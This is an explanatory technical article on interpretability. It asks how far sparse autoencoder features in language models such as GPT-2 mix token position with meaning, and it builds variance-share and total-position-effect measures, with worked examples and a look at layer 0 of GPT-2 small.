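# Measuring how much sparse autoencoder features mix token position with meaning

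## Dictionary features and how token position enters a model's activations

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites a language model's internal activations as a short list of active "features", each of which researchers hope to describe in a few words. Individual neurons in a language model are rarely that easy to describe. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) reports one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Features appear more specific, and researchers usually label them by meaning. But a word's position in the text also affects the activations, and a feature may respond to position as well as meaning, which makes its label incomplete or wrong.

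### From tokens to features

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Each token has an index, which is its position counted from the start of the input. A transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, keeps one vector of numbers per token and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer takes the vector as input and adds its output to it, and the running total is called the residual stream. A layer consists of attention, which carries information from earlier tokens to later ones, and a feed-forward network, which works on each token separately.

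An SAE takes one activation vector x and rebuilds it. In the form that Bricken and colleagues used, an encoder first computes an activation strength for every feature i:

fᵢ(x) = ReLU( wᵢ · (x − b) + cᵢ )

A decoder then adds up the features' directions, each multiplied by its strength:

x̂ = b + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here wᵢ holds the feature's encoder weights, cᵢ is its bias, b is a bias vector that all features share, and dᵢ is the unit vector giving the feature's direction in activation space. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so a negative cᵢ works as a threshold.

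Suppose the activation has only two entries, and x − b = (2.0, 0.5). A feature with weights (0.8, 0.6) and bias −1.0 fires at strength 1.6 + 0.3 − 1.0 = 0.9. If its direction is also (0.8, 0.6), it contributes (0.72, 0.54) to the reconstruction, and other features have to supply the rest. On another token, where x − b = (0.5, 0.5), the sum is 0.4 + 0.3 − 1.0 = −0.3, so the feature does not fire.

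The dictionary usually has far more entries than the activation has dimensions. Bricken and colleagues decomposed 512 neurons into anything from 512 to 131,072 features. With so many directions available, countless combinations would rebuild x, and training has to favour those with few active features. The usual loss does this with a penalty:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second, the L1 penalty, charges for every unit of activation strength, at a rate λ that the researcher sets. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, dropped the penalty and used a rule called TopK, which keeps the k strongest features on each token and sets the others to zero. They trained such SAEs on the residual stream of GPT-2 small, an openly available OpenAI model. Under either design active features are expensive,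 which matters further on. (Some papers call a dictionary entry a "latent" and keep "feature" for the property that the model itself represents.)

### What a label claims

Training does not assign meanings to features, so researchers have to infer them. They run the model over a large body of text, collect the passages on which a feature fires most strongly, and look for what those passages share, either by eye or with the help of another language model. A label such as "the word *river*" means that the feature fires wherever the word occurs and nowhere else. Bricken and colleagues also require a good description to hold on diverse text, including synthetic examples written to test it, and to agree with the feature's effect on later layers.

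Top passages are weak evidence for either claim. Gao and colleagues describe a feature that fired at the end of "don't stop" and "can't stop", yet an automated grader gave the label "stop" a high score. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) reports the opposite error for a feature in Google's Gemma 2 2B that seemed to detect tokens starting with S. It did not fire on "short", where a feature for that word had absorbed the first-letter information.

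Position can also make a feature look simpler than it is. A displayed passage shows the words around a token but seldom the token's index, so a feature that fires on "river" only near the start of the input would look like an ordinary "river" feature. To guard against this in their automatic descriptions, Gao and colleagues inserted a padding token at the beginning of the text and checked whether the shift made a difference.

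### How position gets in

Word order has to enter a transformer somehow, and GPT-2 takes the direct way. Training produces one vector for every absolute position, and the model adds it to the token's own vector before the first layer. In the notation of Kazemnejad, Padhi and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Positional Encoding on Length Generalization in Transformers*, the input at position j is

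hⱼ = eⱼ + pⱼ

where eⱼ depends only on the token and pⱼ only on the index. An SAE on an early layer of GPT-2 therefore has to rebuild a position vector on every token, or accept the error. The model's behaviour can hang on a single one of these vectors. In GPT2-XL, a larger sibling, attention heads put heavy weight on the first token. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) reports an experiment that exchanged the first position vector with the one for position t, whereupon the heavy weight moved to the t-th token.

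Many newer models, including Meta's Llama, use rotary encoding, which acts inside attention and adds nothing to the residual stream. To decide how much a token at position t should take from a token at position i, attention computes the dot product of a "query" vector from the first and a "key" vector from the second. Rotary encoding first rotates the query by an angle tθ and the key by iθ. The two rotations partly cancel, so the dot product depends on position only through the distance i − t. Under this arithmetic alone, the activations of the same token at positions 50 and 100 could differ only because of neighbouring tokens.

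They differ all the same, and one reason is the causal mask, the rule that a token may attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. Haviv, Ram and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Language Models without Positional Encodings Still Learn Positional Information*, trained models with no position encoding at all and could still read absolute position from their activations. They conjectured that attention lets the model infer how many tokens precede each one. Kazemnejad and colleagues proved that this is possible, with a construction simple enough to follow by hand:

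1. Give all tokens the same key, so that the token at position t spreads its attention evenly and each of the t visible tokens gets weight 1/t.
2. Let the first token carry the value 1 and every other token the value 0.
3. The head's output at position t is then exactly 1/t, and a feed-forward network can turn that number into any function of position.

A causal transformer can derive a position signal of 1/t by attending evenly to all t tokens so far. This still works with rotary encoding, because a query of zeros stays zero when rotated and so gives even attention. The signal becomes less useful later in the sequence, since 1/t falls from 0.1 to 0.05 between positions 10 and 20, but only from 0.0100 to 0.0099 between positions 100 and 101. A proof that suitable weights exist also doesn't show that training finds them. *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (2025) reports experiments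 in which a model with a causal mask and no positional encoding could learn a preference only for the beginning of the sequence, which is much less than a full position code.

Ruscio, Nanni and Silvestri (2026), in *Where does Absolute Position come from in decoder-only Transformers?*, measured how much absolute position affects attention scores in three families of rotary models, Llama, Qwen and Mistral. They fitted the scores using a free parameter for each relative distance, then measured how much more variance absolute position explained. In Llama-3.2-3B, the increase fell from 0.296 over the first five positions to 0.080 over the next seven and 0.016 by positions 25 to 49.

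Ruscio and colleagues removed the mask to measure how much of the leak it caused. Over those first five positions, the mask accounted for 80 per cent of the leak in Qwen, 62 per cent in Llama and 49 per cent in Mistral. They attribute the rest to position-dependent content in the residual stream. The split is rough. The residual-stream part of Mistral's leak is 12 per cent when averaged over all heads but 66 per cent when averaged layer by layer, and these figures are hard to reconcile.

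Part of the residual-stream component comes from the first token. Under a causal mask, that token can attend only to itself. Llama and Mistral start every input with the same special marker, so at each layer its activation is the same in every text. That activation is also about fourteen times as long as a typical activation at later positions. Heads that attend to the marker receive a constant signal, much like the value 1 in the construction above. When Ruscio and colleagues replaced the marker's embedding with that of a random token, 40 per cent of the residual-stream component at the earliest positions disappeared. They could not identify the source of the other 60 per cent. Removing the single direction that best predicted position in Llama-3.2-1B reduced the leak by 3 per cent, so position was not confined to one direction.

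### Absolute and structural position

So far "position" has meant absolute position, the token's index from the start of the input. A token also has a structural position, its distance from a boundary in the text such as the start of its sentence, line or paragraph. The 300th token of a document may be the second token of its sentence. Adding a padding token at the front of the document changes that token's absolute position but not its position in the sentence.

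SAE features track both kinds of position. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, found features in Gemma 2 2B that track the distance from the start of the input, the paragraph or the sentence. The paragraph features did not respond to line breaks that the researchers had inserted merely as formatting, so structural position depends partly on what the text says. Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *When Models Manipulate Manifolds*, studied how Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku decides where to break lines in fixed-width text, and described families of features that track the number of characters in the current line. Labels are little help in finding such features, because when T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* repeated the study on openly available models, the automatic labels often did not mention the features' role in counting.

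In a short input the two kinds of position are easy to confuse, since throughout the first sentence they coincide.

### Three imaginary features

Three invented features illustrate the difference between position and entanglement. The word feature fires on "river" at any position. The window feature fires on any word at absolute positions 10 to 20. The joint feature fires only when "river" appears at positions 10 to 20.

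| Token | Word feature | Window feature | Joint feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| "river" at position 15 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "river" at position 200 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| "table" at position 15 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| "table" at position 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The window feature is a positional feature, a kind researchers have found in GPT-2, and it is easy to label accurately. Only the joint feature is entangled, meaning that its response to the word changes with position. Changing "table" to "river" raises its activation by 1 inside the window and has no effect outside it. A test that computes how much of a feature's variance position explains has to distinguish these cases.

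An SAE can create the joint feature even when the model only adds a word vector to a position vector. Suppose the first entry of the activation is 1 when the word is "river" and the second is 1 when the token is in the window, with each entry 0 otherwise. An encoder with weights (1, 1) and bias −1.5 gives 0.5 when both conditions hold and −0.5 when only one does. ReLU sets the negative value to 0, so the SAE's threshold alone produces a feature that requires both conditions. Later layers of the model may also compute this conjunction, and the resulting feature would look the same.

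### Why sparsity might favour the joint feature

Till's *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (2024) argues that the L1 penalty pushes SAEs towards common combinations. One example is a feature that Bricken and colleagues found for "the" in mathematical prose, which might combine two properties, the word and the subject.

The same arithmetic applies to position. Suppose the word direction and the window direction are orthogonal unit vectors. For "river" at position 15, separate features each fire at strength 1, so the penalty is 2. One joint feature, with a direction midway between them, reconstructs the same vector at strength √2, about 1.41. Under TopK, it uses one of the k places instead of two. The joint feature is sparser only if the separate features don't fire alongside it, so the word feature stops firing at positions 10 to 20. By the definition above, the word feature is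 then entangled too.

Chanin and colleagues proved a version of this for hierarchies, where a specific property never occurs without a general one. If both occur together with probability p₁₁ and the general one alone with probability p₁₀, the expected penalty is

p₁₁(2 − δ) + p₁₀

where δ runs from 0, no merging, to 1, complete merging. Reconstruction is perfect throughout, so the loss falls steadily as δ rises. Their proof lets the merged decoder vector grow longer. With vectors held to length 1, the saving per joint occurrence shrinks from 1 to about 0.59, but it does not vanish.

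It is less clear whether words and positions meet the conditions. In a toy experiment with four known properties, Chanin and colleagues found that an SAE with four entries recovered each property cleanly when they occurred independently, and merged two only when one required the other. In long stretches of ordinary text, a word's index is nearly independent of what the word is, which is a reason to expect separate features. But every token has exactly one identity and one position, and *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar case, in which each object has one of three colours and one of three shapes. A dictionary of six entries needs two active features to represent a blue square, but a dictionary of nine can have an entry for each combination and so needs only one.

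Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on data of this type, with two sets of two properties, in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs, and some did so even when 75 per cent of the examples contained a single property. The researchers acknowledge that the pairs were probably the more natural units in their simplest dataset, where the two strengths always matched. They also expect the effect to weaken as the sets grow and each pair becomes rare.

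GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens in its vocabulary and 1,024 positions, so nearly every pair of one token and one position is rare. If entanglement arises because it lowers an SAE's training loss, it should appear mainly with frequent words and wide ranges of positions. The length of the training texts should matter too, because positions 10 to 20 make up about 1 per cent of a full GPT-2 context but 17 per cent of the 64-token contexts on which Gao and colleagues trained their SAEs.

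The number of active features also affects mixing. *Sparse but Wrong* (2025) reports that SAEs with too few active features per token mix correlated properties to improve reconstruction, and that most commonly used SAEs are in that range. But training may not reach the solution with the lowest loss. Plascencia (2026), in *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram*, trained 200 SAEs on synthetic data with nested properties, for which the ideal optimum is known to merge features in the two-property case. None of the 200 merged them, and none recovered the true dictionary either. The typical learned direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.5 to 0.7 with the nearest true one, where 1 is a perfect match. The fact that merging can lower the training loss is a good reason to look for entangled features in a trained SAE, but it is a poor basis for guessing how many there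 will be.

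## Computing the share of a feature's variance that position explains

To count the features that mix position with meaning, researchers need a score they can compute for every feature in a dictionary. A reader suggested one in a comment on *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning*, a post from the winter 2023–24 cohort of the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars Program. The reader worried that dictionaries would learn "semi-local codes that intermix positional and semantic information", and suggested computing how much of each feature's variance position explains. The reader would be satisfied that the two kinds of information were well separated if every value were close to 0 or 100 per cent. (The reader wrote "every head", but presumably meant every feature.) This comment has no reply in the thread, though the post's authors answered others.

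The post was about attention in GPT-2 small. The researchers trained one dictionary for the queries and one for the keys at each layer they studied. Both dictionaries take the residual stream as input but output the queries or keys of all the layer's heads, so strictly speaking they are not autoencoders. The main training target was the model's attention pattern, so the dictionaries could leave out anything in the residual stream that didn't affect that pattern.

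The researchers did this at layers 2, 6 and 10, counting from 0, with 2,400 features in each dictionary. Most features died in training, meaning they stopped firing altogether. This left 144 query and 524 key features at layer 2, 157 and 256 at layer 6, and 270 and 466 at layer 10. With only 1,817 live features across the six dictionaries, the reader's check would have taken little effort.

The measurement was also worth making because GPT-2 adds position only to the residual stream, so a head that attends to the previous token must use position information in its queries and keys. Some of the live features must therefore carry position, but it is still unclear whether they carry anything else.

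### The position share

The calculation needs only a record of the feature's activations:

1. Run the model on many texts of the same length and record the feature's activation at every token.
2. For each position, average the activation over all the texts.
3. Take the variance of these averages across positions.
4. Divide by the variance of all the recorded activations.

In symbols, with f for the activation, P for the position and E[f | P] for the average activation at position P,

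position share = Var(E[f | P]) / Var(f)

The ratio always lies between 0 and 1, because the total variance is the sum of two parts:

Var(f) = Var(E[f | P]) + E[Var(f | P)]

The last term is the average variance among tokens at the same position, which position cannot explain. The ratio doesn't depend on the shape of the relationship between position and activation. A feature that fires only at positions 10 to 20 scores as high as one that rises steadily through the text, if neither responds to anything else. With few texts, the average activations at each position are noisy, which inflates the share.

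The three imaginary features from the previous section illustrate the ratio. Suppose that half of all tokens are "river" and half are "table", and that half of each appear at position 15 and half at position 200. The word feature averages 1/2 at both positions, so its position share is 0. The window feature averages 1 at position 15 and 0 at position 200, and its share is 100 per cent. The joint feature fires on a quarter of the tokens, so its total variance is 3/16. Its averages at the two positions are 1/2 and 0, which have a variance of 1/16, so position explains one third of the total. The reader's test would flag the joint feature and pass the other two.

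P can also stand for structural position, and the choice can greatly change the result. Suppose a feature fires on the first token of every sentence, in texts of 1,024 tokens where a sentence starts about every 20 tokens. Position in the sentence explains all of the feature's variance, while absolute position explains about 2 per cent, nearly all of it from the first token of the text, where a sentence always starts. A researcher who computed only the share for absolute position would classify this feature as one that tracks meaning.

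### Position and token shares in a translation model

Bau, Belinkov and colleagues had already computed this ratio for single neurons in *Identifying and Controlling Important Neurons in Neural Machine Translation* (2018). Their models were LSTMs, an older type of network, trained on United Nations documents. These LSTMs read a sentence one word at a time and receive no position vector, so any position information in their neurons comes from something like counting.

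The researchers wanted to know which of the 500 neurons in the encoder's top layer mattered most. They reasoned that important neurons should reappear in models trained separately, and they ranked the neurons by how well those of other models matched or predicted them. For the top ten on each ranking, in an English–Spanish model, they reported how much variance disappeared on conditioning on the word's position in the sentence, and how much on conditioning on the token. Five of these neurons cover the range:

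| Neuron | Position | Token | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 464 | 92% | 10% | 102% |
| 260 | 0.71% | 94% | 94.7% |
| 383 | 67% | 6.5% | 73.5% |
| 49 | 11% | 6.1% | 17.1% |
| 124 | 77% | 48% | 125% |

Neurons 464 and 260 come close to the ideal of depending on only position or only the token, with one almost wholly positional and the other almost wholly determined by the token. Neuron 124 clearly falls short of this ideal. Neuron 49 is harder to classify because position explains a fairly small share of its variance and the token explains even less, leaving more than 80 per cent unexplained by either.

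The number of positional neurons among the top ten depended on how the neurons were ranked. One method found each neuron's best match in every other model and scored the neuron by the weakest of those matches. Eight of its top ten neurons had position shares above 60 per cent. Another method scored each neuron by how well all the neurons of another model together could predict it. Three of its top ten were positional, and the other seven followed the token. Bau and colleagues suggest that position is simple enough for a few neurons to represent, whereas information about the token is often spread over many. The table covers only the top neurons in each ranking, so it doesn't show how common mixed neurons were in the model as a whole.

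### Why the two figures can exceed 100 per cent

Neuron 124's two shares add up to 125 per cent, and even neuron 464's add up to 102. This happens because position and token are correlated. Full stops come late in a sentence and certain words tend to open one, so the two shares include some of the same variance.

A purely positional feature can have a substantial token share for this reason alone. Suppose every sentence has 20 words, a feature fires only on the first, and the capitalised word "The" opens 30 per cent of sentences and never occurs elsewhere. Position explains 100 per cent of the feature's variance. Knowing only whether the token is "The" explains about 29 per cent, even though the feature fires on whatever word comes first, so the two shares add up to about 129 per cent.

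The size of the excess is informative. Two shares can add up to at most 1 + r, where r is the strongest correlation between any function of position and any function of the token. Neuron 124's figures therefore imply an r of at least about 0.25 in the test data. (A token that occurs only once raises r artificially, since its average activation is simply its one activation.)

In the extreme case, r is 1. *Decomposing the QK circuit with Bilinear Sparse Dictionary Learning* describes a key feature that fired only on the beginning-of-text marker. If that marker appears at the start of every input and nowhere else, position and token each explain 100 per cent of the variance, and we can't determine which of them the feature responds to without testing inputs where the marker is in a different position.

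Even when position and token are correlated, we can measure what each adds to the other. We average the activation for every combination of position and token, compute the share of variance these averages explain, and subtract the token share. The remainder is what position adds once the token is known. Bau and colleagues did not report the combined share for neuron 124, but it must lie between 77 and 100 per cent. Position therefore adds 29 to 52 percentage points to the token share, and the token adds 0 to 23 to the position share. If the combined share were 77 per cent, the neuron would respond to position alone, but the token would then have to predict position very well.

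### Splitting the variance between position, token and their interaction

When position and token are independent, the overlap disappears and the variance splits cleanly. Absolute position comes close to this in long stretches of ordinary text. Writing T for the token and m for the overall average activation, we can build up the activation in four pieces:

- position: a = E[f | P] − m
- token: b = E[f | T] − m
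- interaction: g = E[f | P, T] − m − a − b
- residual: e = f − E[f | P, T]

The interaction piece is the part of the average for a given token at a given position that the two separate averages fail to predict. The residual contains everything that varies among occurrences of the same token at the same position, such as the effect of the words before it. *On Measuring Intrinsic Causal Attributions in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) gives the general form of this construction, known as the Hoeffding or ANOVA decomposition, for any number of inputs. Each piece is a conditional average minus all the smaller pieces, and the pieces are uncorrelated, so their variances add up:

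Var(f) = Var(a) + Var(b) + Var(g) + Var(e)

Dividing each term by Var(f) gives a position share, a token share, an interaction share and a residual share, which sum to 1. The position share is the same ratio as before.

The total position effect is the position share plus the interaction share. It corresponds to the total Sobol index, also called the total-order index, in variance-based sensitivity analysis, which attributes the variation in a function's output to its inputs. *Look at the Variance! Efficient Black-box Explanations with Sobol-based Sensitivity Analysis* (2021) contrasts this index with the first-order index, which measures a variable's own share without its interactions. The method can be applied to part of a network as well as the whole. *Exploring specialization and sensitivity of convolutional neural networks* (2025) applies it to single neurons in vision networks, and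 it can be applied to an SAE feature in the same way.

Two features can have the same position share and very different interaction shares. In the earlier example of four equally common cases, "river" or "table" at position 15 or 200, a feature that adds 1 for "river" and 1 for position 15 takes the values 2, 1, 1 and 0. Position explains half of its variance, the token explains the other half, and the interaction share is 0. For the joint feature, with values 1, 0, 0 and 0, position, the token and the interaction each explain a third of the variance.

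The additive feature combines two kinds of information, so it rightly fails the reader's test. But it isn't entangled, because changing "table" to "river" raises its activation by 1 at either position. Bau and colleagues did not measure the interaction for neuron 124, so it could be of either type.

### An entangled feature that passes the test

In the four-case example, "river" makes up half of all tokens. SAE features usually respond to something much rarer, and the position share alone is then badly misleading.

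Suppose a feature has activation 1 when a token belongs to a certain class and falls within a certain window of positions, and 0 otherwise. The class makes up a fraction c of all tokens, the window makes up a fraction w of all positions, and the two are independent. We can compute the shares of variance using the fact that a quantity that is 1 with probability x and 0 otherwise has variance x(1 − x).

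1. The feature fires with probability cw, so its total variance is cw(1 − cw).
2. Its average activation is c at positions inside the window and 0 outside. The variance of these averages is c²w(1 − w).
3. Its average activation is w for tokens in the class and 0 for all others. The variance of these averages is w²c(1 − c).
4. Position and token together determine the activation completely, so there is no residual, and the interaction accounts for whatever variance is left.

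Dividing by the total variance gives

position share = c(1 − w) / (1 − cw)

token share = w(1 − c) / (1 − cw)

interaction share = (1 − c)(1 − w) / (1 − cw)

Adding the first and the last gives a simple result:

total position effect = (1 − w) / (1 − cw)

For a class covering 1 per cent of tokens and a window covering 10 per cent of positions, the position share is 0.9 per cent, the token share 9.9 per cent and the interaction share 89.2 per cent. The feature does not respond to its class at 90 per cent of positions, but it counts as semantic under the reader's criterion because its position share is near zero. The total position effect, which adds the interaction share to the position share, is 90.1 per cent and does show the dependence on position.

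The same formulas cover other combinations:

| Class | Window | Position share | Token share | Interaction share | Total position effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| 50% | 10% | 47.4% | 5.3% | 47.4% | 94.7% |
| 1% | 50% | 0.5% | 49.7% | 49.7% | 50.3% |
| 1% | 10% | 0.9% | 9.9% | 89.2% | 90.1% |
| 1% | 90% | 0.1% | 89.9% | 10.0% | 10.1% |

If a feature fires on only one class of tokens, and only within a window of positions, its position share is always smaller than c, the fraction of tokens in that class, however narrow the window. If "river" were one token in 10,000, a feature that fired on it only at positions 10 to 20 of a 1,024-token text would have a position share of about 0.01 per cent and a total position effect of 98.9 per cent. Training pushes SAE features towards firing rarely, so the position share is worst at detecting position dependence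 in the kind of feature it was meant to test.

The position share can be low even for a feature that fires only inside a window, because the share is computed from averages over all tokens. Inside the window, 99 in 100 tokens don't activate the feature, so the average there is only 0.01, barely different from the 0 outside. A high share doesn't have this problem. If position explains nearly all the variance, almost none is left for the token, the interaction or anything else, so the feature is positional.

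A better test would therefore use both the position share and the total position effect. A feature with a position share near 100 per cent is positional, and one with a total position effect near 0 barely depends on position. A feature with a large total effect and a small position share is entangled. The total effect also gives some idea of how severe the entanglement is. For example, a feature might respond everywhere to a class that makes up 1 per cent of tokens, but fire 20 per cent more weakly over half of the positions. That feature is entangled, but its total position effect is only about 1.2 per cent and its label would hardly need changing.

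### Measuring the total effect by moving the text

Computing the interaction share directly requires the average activation for every combination of token and position. GPT-2 has about 51 million combinations, and most of them will have one example or none. Grouping tokens or grouping positions into ranges helps.

Total Sobol indices offer another way to compute this share, without the table. *Advancing Fairness in Natural Language Processing* (2024), which uses them to rank concepts by their importance to a model's decision, defines an input's total index as the variance that remains when every other input is held fixed, averaged over those other inputs and divided by the total variance.

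 For position, that means keeping the text the same and letting only its position vary. If P and P′ are two positions drawn at random and C is the text, then

total position effect = E[(f(P, C) − f(P′, C))²] / (2 Var(f))

The formula includes the 2 because the average squared difference between two independent draws is twice their variance. It gives the right answer for the feature with the 1 per cent class and the 10 per cent window. Moving a token changes the activation only if the token belongs to the class and exactly one of the two positions lies in the window, which has probability 0.01 × 2 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0018. Half of this, divided by the total variance of 0.000999, is 90.1 per cent.

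The two positions have to be drawn from the whole range. Gao and colleagues' check shifts the text by one padding token. If a feature fires only at positions 10 to 20, that shift would change its activation only on tokens that move into or out of those positions.

Guo, Du and Chen (2026), in *Beyond Importance*, used a ratio of the same form for whole attention and feed-forward blocks in GPT-2 small, but did not examine position. They replaced a block's output on one prompt with its output on another, and measured the change in the model's preference for the correct answer over a wrong one. For the first feed-forward block, the ratio was 0.214 when the prompts differed in both their subject and the relation asked about, 0.172 when the subject was the same, and 0.081 when the relation was the same. This suggests that the block's output at that point carried mainly the relation. The same design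 would work with position and text as the two factors.

Guo and colleagues also proved a bound on their index's error, and this bound grows as the inputs become more dependent. A true index cannot exceed 1, so they treat any estimate above 1 as a warning that the replacement has produced activations unlike the model's normal ones. The same check would be sensible for position.

### Token identity as a stand-in for meaning

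So far we have used the token to represent content, but many features respond to more than the token alone. *Tokenized SAEs* (2025) reports that 24 per cent of the features in a dictionary for layer 8 of GPT-2 did not respond to any single token. Some features did not respond to any of the 212,000 most common sequences of up to six tokens, and these showed more interesting semantic behaviour than the rest.

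The figure also varies with the model and the text. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) took features that had ranked highly as candidates for reasoning and measured how much of each feature's total activation came from its 30 strongest tokens. Between 30 and 78 per cent of these features got more than half of their activation from those tokens, depending on the model, layer and dataset.

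Using the token as a stand-in for meaning can hide an entangled feature. Suppose the feature with the 1 per cent class and the 10 per cent window also requires the right context, which occurs half the time, independently of the class and the window. For example, it might fire on "bank" only where the word means a riverbank. The token is the same whichever meaning the word has, so half of the variance moves into the residual. The total position effect falls from 90 to 45 per cent, although the feature is just as confined to its window as before. If the right context occurs only a tenth of the time, the measured effect is 9 per cent.

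In this example, the result can be corrected by dividing the total position effect by the share of variance that position and token explain together, which gives 90.1 per cent in both cases. This works because the context requirement is the same at every position. If position changes how the feature responds to context, that interaction remains in the residual and the correction does not account for it.

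Using part of the preceding text, such as the last ten tokens, as the content factor would capture more of the meaning. Using all of it wouldn't work, because its length determines the token's position, so position couldn't vary while the content stayed the same. Few ten-token strings recur often enough in natural text to give an average at each position, so in practice a researcher has to insert the same passage at several positions, as the formula for moving text requires.

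A topic label, such as "geography" or "law", makes the averages easy to compute because every topic occurs at every position, but it is a poor predictor of which tokens in a text will activate a feature. Suppose all the tokens in the 1 per cent class occur in texts on one topic, which makes up a tenth of the data. With topic as the content factor, the total position effect of the original feature comes out at 9 per cent instead of 90. Treating each document as its own topic also leaves only one token for each combination of document and position, so the interaction cannot be separated from the residual.

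### No results for a whole dictionary

No published study appears to report position shares or total position effects for all the features in an SAE dictionary. Researchers have used other scores to look for positional features. *Expander Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) sorts features into types partly by the entropy of the positions at which they fire, and *What Does a Chemical Language Model Know About Molecules?* (2026) uses rank correlation with position. Neither score divides a feature's variance between position and content, so the reader's question about GPT-2's queries and keys is still unanswered.

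*Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs* comes closest to surveying a dictionary, and it examines the start of GPT-2 small. Before the first attention layer, a token's activation contains no information from the surrounding text, so the token is the only content and the residual share is exactly zero.

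## The first layer of GPT-2 small, where every input can be checked

GPT-2 small has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, so across 128 positions there are about 6.4 million possible sums of a token vector and a position vector. That is few enough to run every sum through an SAE instead of relying on a sample of text. Bilal Chughtai and Yeu-Tong Lau did this in *Understanding positional features in layer 0 SAEs*, an informal note from July 2024 on a few days of work.

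They used an SAE that Joseph Bloom trained on 300 million tokens of web text, in passages of 128 tokens. It has 24,576 features and a standard ReLU encoder, according to *0-RES-JB*, Neuronpedia's online catalogue of its features. *Open Source Sparse Autoencoders for all Residual Stream Layers of GPT2-Small* (Bloom, 2024) reports that the SAE explains 99.15 per cent of the variance in the activations, with an average of 12 features active on each token. About 80 per cent of its features were alive.

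Chughtai and Lau hypothesised that the activation of every feature i would have the form

fᵢ(x_tok + x_pos) = gᵢ(x_tok) + hᵢ(x_pos)

where x_tok is the token vector, x_pos is the position vector, and either gᵢ or hᵢ is zero for every input. Each feature would then respond to the token or to the position, but never to both. In terms of the shares defined earlier, every live feature would have either a position share of 100 per cent or a total position effect of 0.

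They had good reason to expect this. The model only adds the two vectors at this point, so the features divide naturally into those for the token and those for the position, and an SAE ought to find that division. They did not expect the separation to last into later layers, where attention mixes the two kinds of information. The first version of the note described the positional and semantic features at layer 0 as "entirely disjoint", which was changed to "(almost) entirely" in a later version.

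### About 50 features for 128 positions

To find the positional features, Chughtai and Lau gave each feature a score:

pᵢ = max_pos { mean_tok { fᵢ(tok, pos) } }

At each position, the feature's activation is averaged over all the tokens in the vocabulary, and the highest of these averages is the feature's score. The score is adapted from earlier work on position neurons in GPT-2. A feature that fires on every token at positions 40 to 45 gets a high score, while a feature that fires on one word gets a score close to zero.

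The scores dropped off rapidly, and only about 50 of the 24,576 features seemed to be positional. Their activations varied little from token to token, which is good evidence that they follow position. A high score alone would not show this, because a feature could have a high average at every position without responding to position. Bloom mentions that an SAE may have a feature for tokens that begin with a space, which would be one such case.

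Most of the 50 features cover a range of positions, and together they span all 128. Before the ReLU, each one's response is close to a sine wave over the positions, but it rises above zero only once, so the feature fires over a single stretch of text. Each of the first few positions instead has one or more features of its own, which fire more strongly than the features for later positions.

The SAE learns fewer positional features than there are positions because neighbouring position vectors are very similar and the sparsity penalty discourages near-duplicates. The vectors for the earliest positions lie further apart, so those positions get more features. Chughtai and Lau predicted, but did not test, that the number of positional features would change regularly with dictionary size. They also warned that a list of labels, one for each stretch of positions, can be accurate and still not show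 how the features are arranged along a curve.

The count of 50 comes from a single SAE, and another trained on the same layer could give a different number. *SAE Training Dataset Influence in Feature Matching* reports that the choice of training text had the largest effect on which features an SAE learned, and that the random starting weights had a smaller effect.

### How the threshold creates an interaction

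The 50 positional features support half of the hypothesis. The other half is that the thousands of remaining live features should not respond to position. As in the example of the imaginary joint feature, an SAE can combine a word and a position in one feature even when the model only adds them. At layer 0 we can work out exactly where such a combination would come from.

Putting the sum of the two vectors into the encoder formula gives

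fᵢ = ReLU( wᵢ · x_tok + wᵢ · x_pos − θᵢ )

where θᵢ = wᵢ · b − cᵢ collects the constants into a single threshold. We can call wᵢ · x_tok the token term and wᵢ · x_pos the position term. Before the ReLU, moving from one position to another changes the sum by the same amount for every token, so there is no interaction. The ReLU is the only step that can create one.

The formula would not hold if the SAE divided each activation by its own length before encoding it, as some SAEs do. The length depends on the token and the position together, so the token term would change with position. Dividing every activation by the same constant would not cause this problem. Decode Research's *Training Sparse Autoencoders*, the guide to a software library for training SAEs, lists normalisation as an optional setting, and Bloom's description of the training setup does not mention it. Bloom also notes that the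 reconstruction loss grows with the length of the activations, which increases from layer to layer. That would not happen if the SAE first scaled every activation to the same length, so the formula very probably holds for this SAE.

Suppose a feature's token term is 3 for 1 per cent of tokens and 0 for the rest. Its position term is 0 at half the positions and 1 at the other half, and its threshold is 2.5. On the 1 per cent of tokens, the feature fires with strength 3 + 0 − 2.5 = 0.5 or 3 + 1 − 2.5 = 1.5, depending on position. On all other tokens the sum is −2.5 or −1.5, so the feature never fires. Position can therefore triple the feature's strength on the tokens it responds to, but has no effect on other tokens.

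The shares of variance follow in a few steps:

1. The feature's average activation is 0.01 × 1 = 0.01, and the average of its square is 0.01 × (0.25 + 2.25)/2 = 0.0125. The total variance is 0.0125 − 0.0001 = 0.0124.
2. The averages at the two kinds of position are 0.005 and 0.015, which have a variance of 0.000025. The position share is 0.2 per cent.
3. The averages for the two kinds of token are 1 and 0, which have a variance of 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The token share is 79.8 per cent.
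4. There is no residual, so the interaction accounts for the remaining 20.0 per cent.

The total position effect is therefore 20.2 per cent, and the position share again misses nearly all of it.

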